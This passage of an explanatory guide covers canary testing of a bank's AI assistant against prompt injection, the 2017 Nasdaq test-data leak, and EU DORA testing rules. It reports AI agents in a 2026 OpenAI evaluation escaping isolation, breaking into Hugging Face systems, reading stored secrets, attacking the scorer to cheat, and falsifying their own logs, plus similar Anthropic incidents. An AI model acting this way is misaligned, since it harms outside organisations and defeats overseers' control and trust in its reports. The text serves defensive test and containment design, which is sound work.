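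They then showed the tested model one test and one real conversation and asked which was more realistic. A model that could not tell them apart would choose the test half the time. Claude Sonnet 4.6 chose the test 10% of the time before the improvement and 26% afterwards, and GPT-5.5 went from 1% to 6%. In separate coding tests, running Sonnet 4.6 in the software of a real coding agent raised the share from 9% to 21%. Using both methods worked better than either alone, but the models could still recognise most of the tests.

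Making the tests more realistic also made them drift from their original purpose. The drift was worst when GPT-5.5 supplied the criticism, which mentioned the test's goal only about 9% of the time, compared with 49% for Claude Opus 4.8. If the bank uses a model to make its canary letters sound more natural, it should check that the hidden instruction is still there and that its meaning hasn't changed.

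Realism also changed how the models behaved. Sonnet 4.6 tended to refuse when a test's harmful purpose was explicit, but more often went along when the harm was part of routine work. GPT-5.5's behavior was less worrying in the realistic tests. Much of its earlier misconduct had been drastic steps that nobody requested, such as emailing a regulator, and the more realistic situations gave it less reason to take them. An artificial canary can make an AI system look either better or worse than it is, whereas a badly aligned X-ray image only made a threat easier for airport screeners to find.

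The bank could build its canaries from real customer letters, with permission and with personal details removed, and add only the hidden instruction. It could then ask the assistant's model to pick out the tests from a mixed pile. The other letters in the pile should be real attacks that the bank has caught, because the model could pick out canaries from ordinary letters just by looking for an attack. For the same reason, the bank should compare its clean control letters with ordinary customer letters. It should also expect some mistakes, since GPT-5.2 labelled about one in twenty real conversations as tests.

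### Replay compared with live canaries

Replay can test a new model before any customer uses it, while canary inputs can test it only after it goes live. A successful attack in a replay moves no money. Replay also covers thousands of ordinary situations that nobody at the bank would have thought to write down.

Replay can easily miss rare failures. OpenAI does not expect its method to measure behaviour that occurs less than once in 200,000 messages. If a failure occurs once in ten million conversations, a replay of one million has only about a 10% chance of containing it. Replayed traffic may also contain too few attacks to estimate precisely how often a model misses them. If one customer letter in 1,000 contains a hidden instruction, 10,000 replayed letters will include about ten attacks. Even if the new model resists all ten, its true miss rate could be as high as 26%.

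The bank can get around this by adding canary payloads to replayed conversations. It can then test as many attacks as it wants in realistic conversations, at no risk to customers. But these tests still leave out the live system, including the filters, payment limits and alerts around the model. The 21-fold error at OpenAI shows how much these surroundings can matter, even when the company replaying the conversations also runs the production system.

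Replaying single answers also leaves out the user's reaction to the new answer, so it misses attacks in which a fraudster rephrases a failed request. In early experiments, OpenAI found no meaningful improvement from simulating several turns, but those experiments aimed to predict average rates, not to imitate a determined attacker.

For these reasons, the bank should probably run its attack loop and most of its replays on a copy, and reserve live canaries for the parts the copy lacks. It can also send the same canaries to both. If the copy handles 95% of 300 independent canaries correctly and the live assistant only 85%, the 10-point difference has a margin of error of about 5 points, so it is probably not due to chance. If both use the same model and system prompt, the bank should look for the fault in its servers, filters or settings.

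## Nasdaq's test prices in 2017 and how to keep test data apart

A canary input sent to a live system can travel further than the operator intended, as the Nasdaq stock exchange's test data did on July 3, 2017. Several financial data services displayed the test prices as if they were real. Amazon appeared to have lost most of its value, and shares in the game developer Zynga to have risen more than thirtyfold.

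The prices came from a data feed that combines quotes and trades in Nasdaq-listed shares from all US exchanges. Nasdaq runs it for an industry committee called the Unlisted Trading Privileges (UTP) Plan. Data companies pass the prices on to traders, websites and other data companies. US regulators require exchanges to test their software regularly, as Corvo explains in *Market Data Glitch Shows Tech Companies’ Stock Prices Crashing* (2017). A Nasdaq spokesman quoted in Bloomberg's *Nasdaq Stocks Show Wild Swings; Exchange Cites Third Parties* (2017) said the test data went out every day.

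### What appeared on the screens

The US market closed at 1 p.m. that Monday, three hours early, because the next day was Independence Day. By about 6:30 p.m., false prices had appeared on screens. Many of the affected shares were shown at the same price, $123.47, which looked like a fall of 87% for Amazon from its opening price of $972.79. WatersTechnology's *Data Error Hits Nasdaq Tech Stocks on Key Finance Websites* counted 24 affected securities. Bindi, in *Amazon, Apple, Google stock prices go haywire due to 'improper' use*, names Bloomberg, Google Finance, Reuters and Yahoo Finance among the services that showed the false prices. Nasdaq's own website showed the correct prices.

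News reports disagree about some of the shares. DW's *Nasdaq glitch sees one stock rise 3,000%* (2017) reported that Microsoft rose by 79%, but Bloomberg reported that it fell by more than half. The displayed prices probably differed between services or changed during the evening. A test script may be the reason. Nasdaq's *The UTP Plan Quotation Data Feed (UQDF)* (2009), an older technical manual for the feed, describes one that runs through the full range of values a message can contain.

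Nasdaq's spokesman said nobody traded at the false prices. Bloomberg terminals also showed trading halts in several shares. These notices may have been test messages too, because the feed's trading day ends at 5 p.m. on early-close days, so there was no trading left to halt by 6:30. 9to5Google's *Nasdaq glitch sets Alphabet & other shares to $123.47* assumed that automatic protections had caused the halts.

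The market was closed, which limited the damage. James Angel, a finance professor, told Bloomberg that if such mistakes happen, they should happen then. During trading hours, an automated trading program could have acted on the false prices before anyone noticed.

### Test prices without a marker

Nasdaq blamed outside companies that had "improperly consumed and propagated" its test data. Bloomberg LP, the news agency's parent company, declined to comment. Google said its prices came from a data partner, which had received them from Nasdaq. Google therefore depended on its partner to recognise the test data and remove it.

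Nasdaq's test prices in July 2017 probably carried no marker, though even a marker protects only where every recipient reads it. According to Nasdaq's 2009 manual, test data sent during operating hours carried either a code in the message header or the symbol of an invented share. Outside those hours, Nasdaq sent "unmarked test data" and told customers to protect their databases. UTP Plan's *Transmission Schedule*, which also describes later changes, still has nearly the same warning, so the warning very likely applied in July 2017.

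Recipients then had to tell test prices from real ones by the time of day. The feed's trading day normally ends at 8 p.m., but on July 3 it ended at 5 p.m. A data service that assumed the usual hours would have treated a 6:30 p.m. price as after-hours trading. This is an inference, but it would explain why a daily test caused trouble on that particular day.

Nasdaq's closing message may have been a better guide than the clock to when the real prices ended. Nasdaq asked recipients to treat every message after 5:16 p.m. as test data and delete it. In the 2009 timetable, the last message of a normal day went out at 8:16 p.m. and marked the end of transmissions. Moving that message three hours earlier gives 5:16 p.m. If the timetable was still the same in 2017, recipients could have used the closing message to separate real prices from test data, even on a short day.

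### What changed afterwards

In November 2017, the UTP Plan introduced separate channels for evening tests. A service that receives only the live channels no longer gets those test prices at any hour. The UTP Plan does not say that the July episode was the reason. It still warns that unmarked test data may appear on the live channels outside market hours.

Those hours are due to shrink on December 6, 2026, when the feed starts running about 23 hours a day, five days a week. dpa-AFX's *Nasdaq Moves To Nearly Round-The-Clock Trading With New 23/5 Schedule* reports that Nasdaq's new overnight session will start at 9 p.m., half an hour before the usual evening test. On weeknights, the time of day will therefore hardly help to distinguish test prices from real ones. Anyone who still relies on the time will also need a holiday calendar, because UTP Plan's *SIP Extended Trading Hours Implementation*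 (2026) rules out a session on the evening before a US holiday.

The feed's current manual, UTP Plan's *UTP Data Feed Services Specification* (2026), includes a one-letter "authenticity" code that can mean live, test, demo or deleted. The code seems to describe a security rather than an individual price. If so, it can identify an invented share but not an invented price for a real share such as Apple.

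Even a clear label doesn't help if the receiving software ignores it. The consumer broker Robinhood has a page, *Nasdaq Test Symbol*, for the invented share ZVZZT, with a price of $22.28 and a standard notice about a registration statement for the securities. A person can see from the name that this is not a company, but the software that built the page evidently treated it like one.

### Isolating a canary in the bank's assistant

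The invented bank's assistant serves customers around the clock, so the bank can't separate canaries from real letters by handling them at different times. It needs isolation that works while both pass through the same services.

**Test accounts.** The bank creates a few fictional customers with some ordinary account history so that they don't stand out. These customers can see only invented data. As before, each hidden instruction is to send a refund to another account the bank owns, so the money stays inside the bank even if every other measure fails.

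**A marker travels with each request.** The bank's website gives every upload, real or test, a random request number. Before the document moves on, a small program checks whether the document is in the register of canaries and, if so, adds the request number to its entry. Each service then passes the number to the next, as engineers already do to trace requests through large systems. The model receives only the text of the letter, while the software around it keeps the number and attaches it to any tool call the assistant makes.

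The injection filter can safely handle a random number because a canary's number looks like any other and the filter has no access to the register. A field marked "test" would be simpler, but the filter could read that too. Using random numbers also makes a lost marker easier to notice, because a service that drops them does so for all customers, and the bank can refuse any request that arrives without one.

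If the assistant obeys the hidden instruction, it calls the refund tool. The tool looks up the request number, finds that it belongs to a canary, and stores the proposed refund in a separate record instead of sending it to the payment system. It then gives the assistant a normal reply with a reference number, because an unusual reply could change what the assistant does next.

Other tools need their own rules. Canary emails go to a mailbox that the bank owns, while a tool that only looks up an account balance can work normally. A tool without a test version should refuse any canary call. Otherwise, a newly connected tool would act on canaries for real until someone remembered to change it.

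Test traffic needs limits on rate and spending because it can cause harm even if everybody recognises it as a test. WatersTechnology's *Reuters Hit By Data Delays* describes an older case in which Reuters ran test data for new feeds through its system during trading hours. Some Nasdaq prices then arrived 17 seconds late just after the market opened, and some Toronto prices were 15 seconds late a few minutes afterwards.

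Thirty canaries a day are a light load for a bank that receives 10,000 letters, but a fault in the sending program could make it send thirty a second. The bank should therefore enforce the rate limit outside that program. It also needs to limit the total value of the refunds that canaries can propose and the number of model and tool calls per canary, since an assistant that gets stuck may repeat the same call many times.

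The bank has already decided to break off the test if a refund gets past the proposal stage, and this stop should be automatic. The bank can add other conditions, such as a canary reaching a system that should never receive one, or real customers waiting longer for answers. The stop has to cancel canaries already in progress as well as block new ones. The payment system should be able to trigger it without going through the assistant or the program that sends the canaries. The bank can rehearse the stop on its test copy by deliberately causing one of these conditions.

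After recording the result, the bank deletes the document, the conversation and everything else with that request number. It then searches for a distinctive phrase from the payload, in case a copy has lost its number. The bank must keep the log and the register entry, because if a service stalls and retries a request two days later, a canary whose entry has expired will look like a customer's letter.

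This table shows which parts of the bank's system can recognise a canary.

| Component | Can it look up the register? | What it does with a canary |
|---|---|---|
| Upload page | Only the small program that records the request number | Accepts the document like any other |
| Injection filter | No | Checks the text and raises an alert if it finds an attack |
| Assistant's model | No, and it never receives the request number | Reads the letter and answers |
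| Refund tool | Yes | Runs its usual checks, records the proposal and gives a normal reply |
| Payment system | Yes | Refuses the payment and triggers the stop |
| Alert queue | Yes | Sorts alerts after the filter has raised them |
| Statistics and training exports | Yes | Leave the canary out |

### If the marker gets lost

Suppose a new version of the program that extracts text from documents attaches the wrong request numbers. A canary arrives, the assistant obeys it, and the refund tool finds nothing in the register. If the tool relied on the register alone, it would treat the refund as real.

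The account that would receive the money is a second sign. It is independent of the request number, so a single fault is unlikely to affect both. The refund tool can compare the two before it does anything.

| Request in the register? | Refund to a test account? | What the refund tool does |
|---|---|---|
| Yes | Yes | Records the proposal without passing it on |
| No | No | Handles the refund normally |
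| No | Yes | Holds the refund and triggers the stop, because a marker is probably missing |
| Yes | No | Holds the refund and triggers the stop, because the money would leave the test |

In the example, the request is not in the register but the refund would go to a test account, so the tool holds the refund and no money moves. The bank learns that its assistant followed a hidden instruction and that its request numbers are unreliable.

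The last row also covers mistaking something real for a test, which Nasdaq's data customers did not do. If a canary's number ends up in a customer's letter, the tool might record a legitimate refund without paying it, while the assistant tells the customer that the money is on its way. With the second check, a member of staff sees the refund and can release it.

A fraudster might try to cause this confusion deliberately, hoping the bank will mistake a real attack for its own test and ignore it. This is another reason to let only the bank's testers add entries to the register. A match should never switch off the filter or cancel an alert before someone has compared the match with the canary's log.

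### Where canaries stay behind

Nasdaq asked its customers to purge test prices from their databases. An AI system may store a canary in more places than a price database stores a test price, and in some of those places the canary can still affect the system's behaviour.

The first is conversation memory, which some assistants use to store notes about a customer and read them again in later conversations. If the bank's assistant stores the hidden instruction, it may follow that instruction a week later, when no test is running. The Wikipedia agent mentioned earlier had a similar problem, since the refusal string probably stayed in its stored context after it could no longer reach the original page. The bank can keep each customer's memory separate and reset the test customer's memory after every canary. The reset should restore an ordinary history, not a blank one.

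A search index can bring a canary into a real customer's case. Suppose the assistant searches old complaints to see how the bank handled similar cases. A real customer complains about a card fee, and the search finds a canary letter on the same subject. The assistant then reads the letter's hidden instruction while working under the real customer's request number. The refund tool would hold a refund to the test account because the two signs don't match, but the customer might still get a strange answer.

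The bank can prevent this by keeping canaries in a separate index that only test customers' searches can reach. Deleting the original letter isn't enough if the index has its own copy of the text, a summary, or the list of numbers that represents its meaning.

Canaries are hardest to remove from training data, because the bank can't simply delete one document from a model that has learned from it. The model may then pass later tests only because it recognises the letter. It could also learn the wrong behaviour if the bank trains on conversations that ended without a complaint, and the assistant obeyed a canary in one of them. The bank should use the register to exclude canaries before each training run.

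The model's supplier receives the text of the letter but can't read the register. Like Google in 2017, it handles test data that someone who handled it earlier could have identified. The bank can use its contract to stop the supplier from training on the bank's traffic. It should also tell the supplier about the tests in advance, since repeated attacks from one customer might trigger the supplier's own safeguards.

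The bank has to remove canaries from its usage data before anyone calculates a total. If customers send ten real attacks a day and the bank sends thirty canaries, a simple count gives forty attacks, four times the true number. Someone who sees only the total can't correct it later. The same applies to customer numbers, average response times and any fraud model that uses these figures.

The last place is the fraud analysts' alert queue. If the filter catches all forty attacks and raises no false alarms, three quarters of the alerts are tests. Analysts would soon expect any alert to be a test, and might treat a real one less seriously. The bank can let the filter raise every alert as usual, then have a program compare the canary alerts with the register and pass only a few of them to the analysts, to test whether they respond correctly. These alerts need a time limit, so that nobody blocks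 an account or calls the police before learning that the attack was a test.

### What isolation costs

Each of these measures makes the test a little less like real use. The feed's operators faced this trade-off when they prepared for the longer trading hours in 2026. They already had separate test channels, but they scheduled six industry tests on the live channels so that participants could test in conditions close to production (SIP Operating Committees, *SIPs Receive SEC Approval for Extended Trading Hours Initiative*, 2026). They scheduled each test between Friday night and Saturday noon, when there is no trading session, so they planned to rely on timing again, instead of separate channels, to keep test data apart from real data.

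For the bank, the choice mainly concerns the refund tool. If the bank replaces the entire tool with a stub (a stand-in that only returns a reply), a canary shows whether the assistant tried to send a refund, but not whether the real tool would have rejected the amount or asked a person to approve it. Every canary could pass for months while a fault in the approval rule goes unnoticed.

The bank can reduce this gap by making the test version branch off as late as possible. In the design above, the real refund tool runs all its checks, and only the last step, handing the proposal to the payment system, is different. The canary then also tests the limit on amounts and the approval rule. But more real software handles the canary, so a mistake in more places could turn the test into a payment.

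A bug in the code that recognises canaries could divert real refunds into the test record. The bank can check for this every day by comparing the number of refunds in that record with the number of canaries known to have triggered a refund proposal. Any extra refund probably belongs to a customer who is still waiting for it.

Even then, the payment system remains untested. The bank can test it separately by sending one cent from one of its own accounts to another through the real refund tool, with staff watching. This requires an exception to the rule that blocks refunds to test accounts, and the exception should expire after one payment. The test moves real money, so the bookkeepers need to know about it in advance. It takes too much work to run thirty times a day, but the bank could run it every month and after each change to its payment software.

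## An evaluation that broke into another company's systems

In July 2026, AI agents that OpenAI was testing got out of their test environment and broke into the live systems of Hugging Face, a company that hosts AI models and datasets. OpenAI was running a capability evaluation to find out how well its models could hack, so it wanted their attacks to work. In a canary test, by contrast, the payload is harmless even when the attack succeeds. The case still matters for canary testing because the evaluation harmed another company's production system even though OpenAI thought it had isolated the test.

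In the ExploitGym evaluation, a model receives software with a known flaw and has to develop a working attack. To prove success, it must retrieve a hidden string, the flag. The agents ran on GPT-5.6 Sol and on a research model that OpenAI never planned to release. OpenAI had switched off the filters that normally block hacking to measure what the models could do without them. The agents had no direct internet access and could install software only through an internal service that many test computers shared.

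### Warning signs from May to July

OpenAI meant most of these agents to work alone. According to OpenAI's technical report, an agent in a training run left a note in the shared service on May 12, asking other agents for a missing file. Others found such notes and added their own, turning the service into a message board. By May 26, agents had also used the service to reach the internet. An internal team noticed both problems around that time, but the leaders who handled the later incident did not know how significant the problems were.

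On June 27, a security tool raised an alert about scanning inside the research network. Staff traced the scanning to ExploitGym and found that agents were using the service as a message board. On-call staff advised that the run could continue. Agents had gained administrator control of the service the day before.

The agents' activity overloaded the service, which failed late on July 4. The next day, responders found that someone had taken control of it. They took it offline, revoked the agents' credentials and rebuilt it. OpenAI resumed its hacking evaluations on July 7, and the agents were back on the internet by a different route on July 8.

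### The intrusion, and who noticed

| Date in July | What happened |
|---|---|
| 8 | Agents reach the internet and set up a new message board |
| 10 | An agent finds 14 working credentials of Hugging Face users, exposed online, and shares them |
| 11–13 | Agents break into Hugging Face's production systems |
| 16 | Hugging Face announces the intrusion without knowing who was behind it |
| 17 | OpenAI asks Hugging Face, as a customer, whether the intrusion affected OpenAI's data |
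| 19 | An alert at OpenAI leads staff to start shutting down the evaluation |
| 20 | OpenAI finds the connection and informs Hugging Face |
| 21 | OpenAI informs the public |

Hugging Face noticed the break-in first, and its *Security incident disclosure* (2026) credits a system that uses language models to sort real security signals from daily noise. The company closed the flaws, rebuilt the affected machines, revoked credentials and reported the break-in to law enforcement. It found no evidence that the intruder had altered public models or datasets, but the intruder had accessed some internal datasets and credentials. OpenAI later established that its agents had run code on 41 of Hugging Face's servers and downloaded four private code repositories.

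Hugging Face also had trouble investigating. It first gave the attack records to commercial AI models, but their safeguards could not distinguish an investigator from an attacker and blocked the requests. It then used an open-weight model on its own computers.

OpenAI's alert came eight days after the break-in began. Staff started shutting down the evaluation about five and a half hours later. In the meantime, agents gained administrator control of an OpenAI research cluster and read 956 stored secrets, including credentials belonging to the security tool that had raised the alert.

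The two companies made the connection almost by accident. OpenAI's staff found Hugging Face credentials among files that the agents had stored on another company's service, and contacted Hugging Face so it could revoke them. Willison (2026) recounts in *Now we have a timeline of the OpenAI accidental attack* that Hugging Face had already revoked them. Hugging Face had also found the name of an OpenAI server during its investigation.

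In a July 28 update to its first public statement, OpenAI (2026) reported that the agents had also used exposed credentials to enter four accounts on four services besides Hugging Face. They used one account to relay traffic and another to store data, and only read from the other two. OpenAI said it was notifying the owners of the services directly.

### Whether the usual safeguards would have caught it

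OpenAI's technical report concludes that the safeguards in its commercial products would have flagged the activity. OpenAI ran three checks after the incident:

- Its filters against dangerous hacking would have marked the models' answers in ExploitGym as unsafe.
- With the system prompt and surrounding software of a commercial product, the models' tendency to attack systems outside the task fell to less than a hundredth of its earlier level.
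- A second model that reviews risky actions before they run would have flagged most of the dangerous actions in each run that OpenAI checked.

The result for the filters is the least informative because the hacking that OpenAI had assigned would also trigger a filter against hacking, which is why the company had turned it off. The other two results are more relevant because they concern actions outside the task, but OpenAI describes these experiments as preliminary.

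OpenAI's *The Hugging Face incident and the road ahead* (2026) makes a similar claim about chain-of-thought monitoring, in which software searches a model's written reasoning for signs of misconduct. It says OpenAI's current monitors would have alerted the security team more than a day before the break-in at Hugging Face. OpenAI already monitored many training runs this way, but not these evaluations. The claim may be right, but an alert only helps if somebody acts on it, and on June 27 the staff who received one let the run continue.

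OpenAI has since announced several changes. High-risk tests must now run in virtual machines behind two separate layers of network isolation. The company also requires chain-of-thought monitoring for training and evaluations in which a model at least as capable as GPT-5.6 Sol uses tools. If staff can't establish within 30 minutes that one of the most severe alerts is a false alarm, they are expected to pause the activity. OpenAI is also writing clearer rules about who can stop a run and who can approve restarting it.

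Among other changes, OpenAI is adding tripwires and automated probes that regularly check whether the controls in its research environment work, which is close to canary testing. If it had regularly sent a harmless request for an outside website through the shared service, by the same route the agents used, it might have learned in May that the isolation was incomplete.

### Gone rogue, or cheating on a test

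The cybersecurity professor Alan Woodward disagrees with the many headlines that described the agents as rogue. He told Stokel-Walker (2026), in *The real danger in OpenAI’s Hugging Face hack*, that the system did what OpenAI had asked and cheated to do it. Hugging Face similarly describes the intrusion as an attempt to steal the test's solutions, in a reconstruction of about 17,600 actions quoted in Schneier (2026), *More on the OpenAI Agent’s Attack on Hugging Face*.

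Marius Hobbhahn, head of the AI safety organisation Apollo Research, told Stokel-Walker that "rogue" fits if it means behaviour far outside what OpenAI intended, rather than malicious goals. Hacking another company was clearly not an acceptable way to complete the task.

The most detailed evidence comes from three researchers whom OpenAI invited to investigate, two from the evaluation organisation METR and one from Redwood Research. METR's *Brief independent investigation of agents’ behavior, reasoning and collaboration* (2026) counts about 1,200 agents that used the message board, of which about 700 joined the attack. Within hours of finding each other, the agents worked out how to produce the flag for any task, but they believed the scoring program would also check how they had obtained it. They attacked Hugging Face mainly to learn how the scoring worked so they could fool it. OpenAI's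 version of the test had no such check, so the attack could not have improved their scores.

Impossible tasks contributed to this. Of the 898 tasks, 198 had never been solved by any OpenAI model, and these made up 93% of the tasks agents discussed on the board. An unsolved task was therefore more than forty times as likely to be discussed there as a solved one.

The agents' written reasoning makes it hard to argue that they simply misunderstood their task. One noted that attacking Hugging Face was "arguably unauthorized" and that the goal was still to find a solution. Some agents refused to take part because they considered the attack unethical. Others had stopped working on their own tasks to gain access and collect information for the group. Hobbhahn's description seems the most accurate: the goal came from OpenAI, but many agents pursued it by means they had recognised as out of bounds.

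This evidence has gaps. When Forlini (2026) reported on the findings in *OpenAI, independent firms publish reports on rogue AI attack on Hugging Face*, OpenAI had not published its prompt, so outsiders could not tell whether it had told the agents to leave other companies alone. METR's team spent six days at OpenAI and needed AI agents to get through more than a thousand very long transcripts. Jackson and Ford (2026) object in *The report into OpenAI’s escaping models reveals a deeper problem* that OpenAI chose the investigators and decided what they could see.

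### Similar cases at Anthropic

OpenAI's announcement prompted Anthropic to review 141,006 of its own evaluation runs. Anthropic's *Investigating three real-world incidents in our cybersecurity evaluations* (2026) describes three incidents, the earliest from April, in which Claude models gained access to the systems of real organisations. Anthropic had told the models in the prompt that they had no internet access, but they did not have to break out because a misunderstanding with an outside evaluation company had left the connection open.

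In one of these incidents, Claude published a malicious program in a public software registry. The program was available for about an hour and ran on 15 real systems, including one at a security company. In another, the model realised that its target was real and continued in all four runs. Only the newest of the three models stopped when it recognised a real target. *Anthropic Reveals Yet Another Cybersecurity Incident* (Muncaster, 2026) reported a fourth case in September.

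Anthropic at first considered its three incidents closer to an operational failure than to a failure of the models' alignment. A month later, in *Improving our alignment and security efforts* (2026), it also blamed the models for interpreting evidence in a way that suited them and for being willing to do harm to complete a narrow task. Both explanations matter when designing a test, because clear instructions can help a model that misunderstands its situation, but a barrier it can't get past is needed to stop a model that recognises a limit and ignores it.

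### Limits for tests of AI agents

**Independent barriers.** A small chance of escape adds up quickly when many agents run at once. If each of 1,200 agents has a 0.1% chance of finding a way out, and their chances are independent, the probability that at least one succeeds is

1 − 0.999^1200 ≈ 70%

Once one agent has found a way out, it can tell the others. If a second barrier also fails 0.1% of the time, independently of the first, the chance that each agent gets out falls to one in a million, and the chance that any of the 1,200 gets out falls to about 0.12%.

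This works only if the barriers are independent. OpenAI's network rules blocked direct internet access, but the shared service could reach the internet, so an agent that controlled the service could bypass them. Anthropic admits it had relied largely on a single layer, the configuration of the test environment. It now asks its outside testers to verify the isolation before every evaluation, and to have the model try to escape under close supervision.

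Testers can also give agents less reason to look for a way out. Anthropic asks testers to confirm that each task is solvable and to state which systems are off limits. It wants these limits phrased as instructions, such as "You should not access the internet", because a claim that there is no internet access may be false.

A test of an agent needs monitoring while it runs, by a system the agent cannot reach. OpenAI used its strongest monitoring on other work, and Anthropic generally reviewed only a sample of its evaluation transcripts afterwards. At OpenAI, agents tried to falsify the records of their own actions. METR found small falsifications in about 7% of the transcripts it examined, although OpenAI says the attempts it observed did not affect the logs its monitors use.

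In a hacking test, scanning a network looks like normal work, which may be why staff were not more worried on June 27. The rule for stopping a run should therefore depend on where the activity takes place. If an agent contacts any system not on the test's list, the run should pause automatically, before anyone has worked out why. With such a rule, OpenAI would have stopped the run at least two weeks before the break-in at Hugging Face.

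The rule also has to cover restarting. OpenAI halted the agents' access on July 5 and repaired the flaws it knew about. But the responders did not understand the significance of the message board, and the agents rebuilt it a day after the evaluations resumed. Before a restart, someone should be able to explain what the agents were doing and why it can't happen again.

Testers need a prepared way to notify outsiders, because they can't count on a victim to notice an intrusion. Hugging Face noticed, but the two organisations that Anthropic first reached had detected nothing. Anthropic identified its incidents on Friday, July 24, and notified the organisations the following Monday, but by July 30 it had still not reached the third.

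A tester can prepare most of this in advance. The tester needs someone with the authority to send a warning at any hour, security contacts for the services an agent might plausibly reach, and a short draft message. The message should give the times of the activity, the accounts and addresses involved, any data the agent may have copied, and the credentials the recipient should revoke. The tester should send it as soon as there is good reason to suspect a connection, because stolen credentials remain usable during the investigation.

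The tester can also keep a list of the internet addresses its test traffic could come from, and publish a contact for them. A victim that finds one of these addresses in its logs then knows whom to call. Hugging Face had to report an unknown attacker to law enforcement, and The Record's *OpenAI models behind breach of Hugging Face systems, companies say* noted it was unclear whether the company would withdraw the complaint.

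### What a text-only canary needs

A text-only canary goes to a system that can only produce text. The invented bank might have a second assistant that answers questions about opening hours and fees and has no tools, so it can't break into another company's systems. If a canary gets it to reveal its system prompt, the result is an embarrassing answer in a test conversation.

| Limit | Agent that can run programs or use a network | Text-only canary |
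|---|---|---|
| Independent barriers | At least two, neither of which the agent can change | None against escape, but the bank still has to keep the text out of real records |
| Monitoring of the test | Continuous, covering every action | A log of each answer, and an alarm if a tool call appears |
| Stop rule | Automatic pause at the first contact outside the list | Stop if a tool call appears, the marker gets lost or the sending program exceeds its limit |
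| Notifying outsiders | Contacts and a draft message for anyone the agent could reach | A contact at the model's supplier, and at any other company that handles the text |

The bank's main assistant falls between the two columns because it can propose refunds and send emails but can't run programs or open its own network connections. Each of its tools needs independent barriers, such as the bank's separate checks on the request number and the receiving account. A misdirected email could still reach a stranger, so the bank also needs a way to notify people outside the bank. The bank probably doesn't need staff on call to watch the model's reasoning during thirty canaries a day.

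The bank should choose the column based on the system's actual connections. An assistant also stops being text-only if another program acts on its answers, for example by opening every link it writes. The bank should check for such connections before the first canary and again after each change to the system, because Anthropic and its evaluation partner mistakenly believed their test machines were offline.

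## European rules for attacks on live financial systems

The EU's Digital Operational Resilience Act (DORA), a 2022 regulation on the financial sector's computer systems, requires selected financial firms to undergo threat-led penetration testing at least every three years. Penetration testers try to break into a system with its owner's permission. In a threat-led test, they imitate attackers who might really target that firm, and they do so on live systems that customers are using.

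The European Central Bank (ECB) published TIBER-EU, a framework for such tests, in May 2018, before DORA became law. It updated the framework in January 2025 to bring it into line with DORA, according to its guide for large banks (ECB, 2025). The ECB's website explains that the update adopted DORA's deadlines and made a joint exercise between attackers and defenders compulsory. *Commission Delegated Regulation (EU) 2025/1190* (European Commission, 2025) sets out the detailed rules for a DORA test, in technical standards that closely follow TIBER-EU.

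### Which firms have to do it

DORA's ordinary testing rules require all but the smallest financial firms to run appropriate tests at least once a year on every system that supports a critical or important function. These tests can include vulnerability scans and source code reviews.

Threat-led tests are only for firms that an authority has selected. In Austria, the financial supervisor (FMA) notifies these firms, according to its web page *DORA*. The selection normally includes systemically important banks, central securities depositories, the largest insurers, and payment institutions that handled more than €150 billion in each of the previous two years. An authority can exempt a firm if the risk doesn't justify a test. It can also ask a selected firm to test more or less often than every three years.

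### One test from start to finish

If the invented bank is systemically important and receives a notification, it has three months to send the authority a project plan, a code name for the test and the name of the person who will lead it. Within six months of the notification, it must also submit a board-approved scope document. This document lists all the bank's critical or important functions, gives a reason for including or leaving out each one, and proposes flags, which are the targets the testers will try to reach. If the bank includes payments, the refund assistant could be in scope, and a flag could be a refund to an account the testers choose.

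A small control team inside the bank manages the test. Only this team, the board, the testers, the threat intelligence provider and the authority may know about it. The bank's defenders, called the blue team, don't know, because people who expect a test are more alert than usual. The authority appoints a test manager and at least one alternate to follow the test. The Commission encourages authorities not to let these people supervise the same bank during the test, so that it remains a learning exercise.

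Before the attack, the control team assesses the risks. The testers might interrupt payments or corrupt data, and so might the blue team, for instance by shutting down a server to stop what looks like a real intruder. The control team must also consider leaks of sensitive information, an escalating crisis and systems that are not fully restored afterwards. If the authority finds the precautions inadequate, the control team has to revise them.

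The bank also has to hire two separate groups. One gathers intelligence about likely attackers and the other carries out the attack.

| Requirement | Threat intelligence provider | External testers |
|---|---|---|
| References from earlier assignments | At least 3 | At least 5 |
| Manager's experience | At least 5 years | At least 5 years |
| Other staff | At least 1 person with 2 years' experience | At least 2 people with 2 years' experience each |
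| Insurance against misconduct and negligence | Yes | Yes |

In exceptional circumstances, a firm may hire people who fall short of these requirements if it takes measures against the extra risk. Banks that the ECB classes as significant must use external testers. Other firms may use their own staff if the authority approves, but they must use external testers every three tests. The intelligence provider must always be external.

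Gathering intelligence usually takes about four weeks. The provider looks for what an attacker could find, such as leaked staff passwords or web addresses that resemble the bank's, and proposes attack scenarios. The leader of the control team chooses at least three, and at most one may be based on a fictional threat or one expected only in the future.

The active attack then lasts at least 12 weeks, with weekly progress reports to the control team and the test managers. If the testers get stuck, the control team can give them a leg-up, meaning information or access that lets them continue. Suppose the bank's injection filter stops every document they upload. The control team could let them place a document behind the filter to see what the assistant and the refund tool would do if a real attacker got that far.

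If someone at the bank notices the attack, the control team keeps the response from escalating and proposes a way to continue in secret. The team's leader can suspend the test if it threatens to damage data or disrupt critical services at the bank or elsewhere. As a last resort, and with the authority's approval, attackers and defenders can continue the test together (purple teaming).

After the attack phase, the control team tells the blue team what has happened. The testers have four weeks to write their report, and the blue team has ten weeks from the end of the attack to write its own. Within those ten weeks, both sides replay the attack step by step and work together on weaknesses they found or could not test. Once the authority has confirmed that both reports are complete, the bank has eight weeks to submit a summary and a repair plan. The plan must give the cause of each weakness and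 name the staff responsible for fixing it.

Finally, the authority issues an attestation that the test followed the rules. A bank can receive one even if the testers reached every flag. If the bank used each deadline in full and kept the attack to 12 weeks, the process would take about 60 weeks from notification to summary, not counting the authority's approval time.

### Which rules are safety limits

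Secrecy, the intelligence work and the 12-week minimum mostly make the attack more realistic. Other rules limit the harm it can do, and the bank can adapt most of these to its canary inputs.

| Safety limit in a DORA test | How it applies to the bank's canaries |
|---|---|
| Testers may not add systems outside the agreed scope | Fully: the bank lists the accounts, tools and records that a canary may touch |
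| Testers may not make uncontrolled changes to data or deliberately interrupt a critical function | Fully: the refund tool records a canary's proposal without paying it, and the sending program has a rate limit |
| The control team assesses the risks beforehand and reviews them during the test | With changes: one assessment can cover many similar canaries, but a new tool or payload type requires another |
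| The leader of the control team can suspend the test | With changes: the stop has to be automatic, and a person decides about restarting |
| Testers remove their tools and securely delete stolen passwords at the end | With changes: the bank cleans up after every canary, since the programme has no end |
| Testers need experience, references and insurance | Mostly unnecessary for fixed, harmless payloads, but sensible if outsiders write new attacks on an agent with powerful tools |

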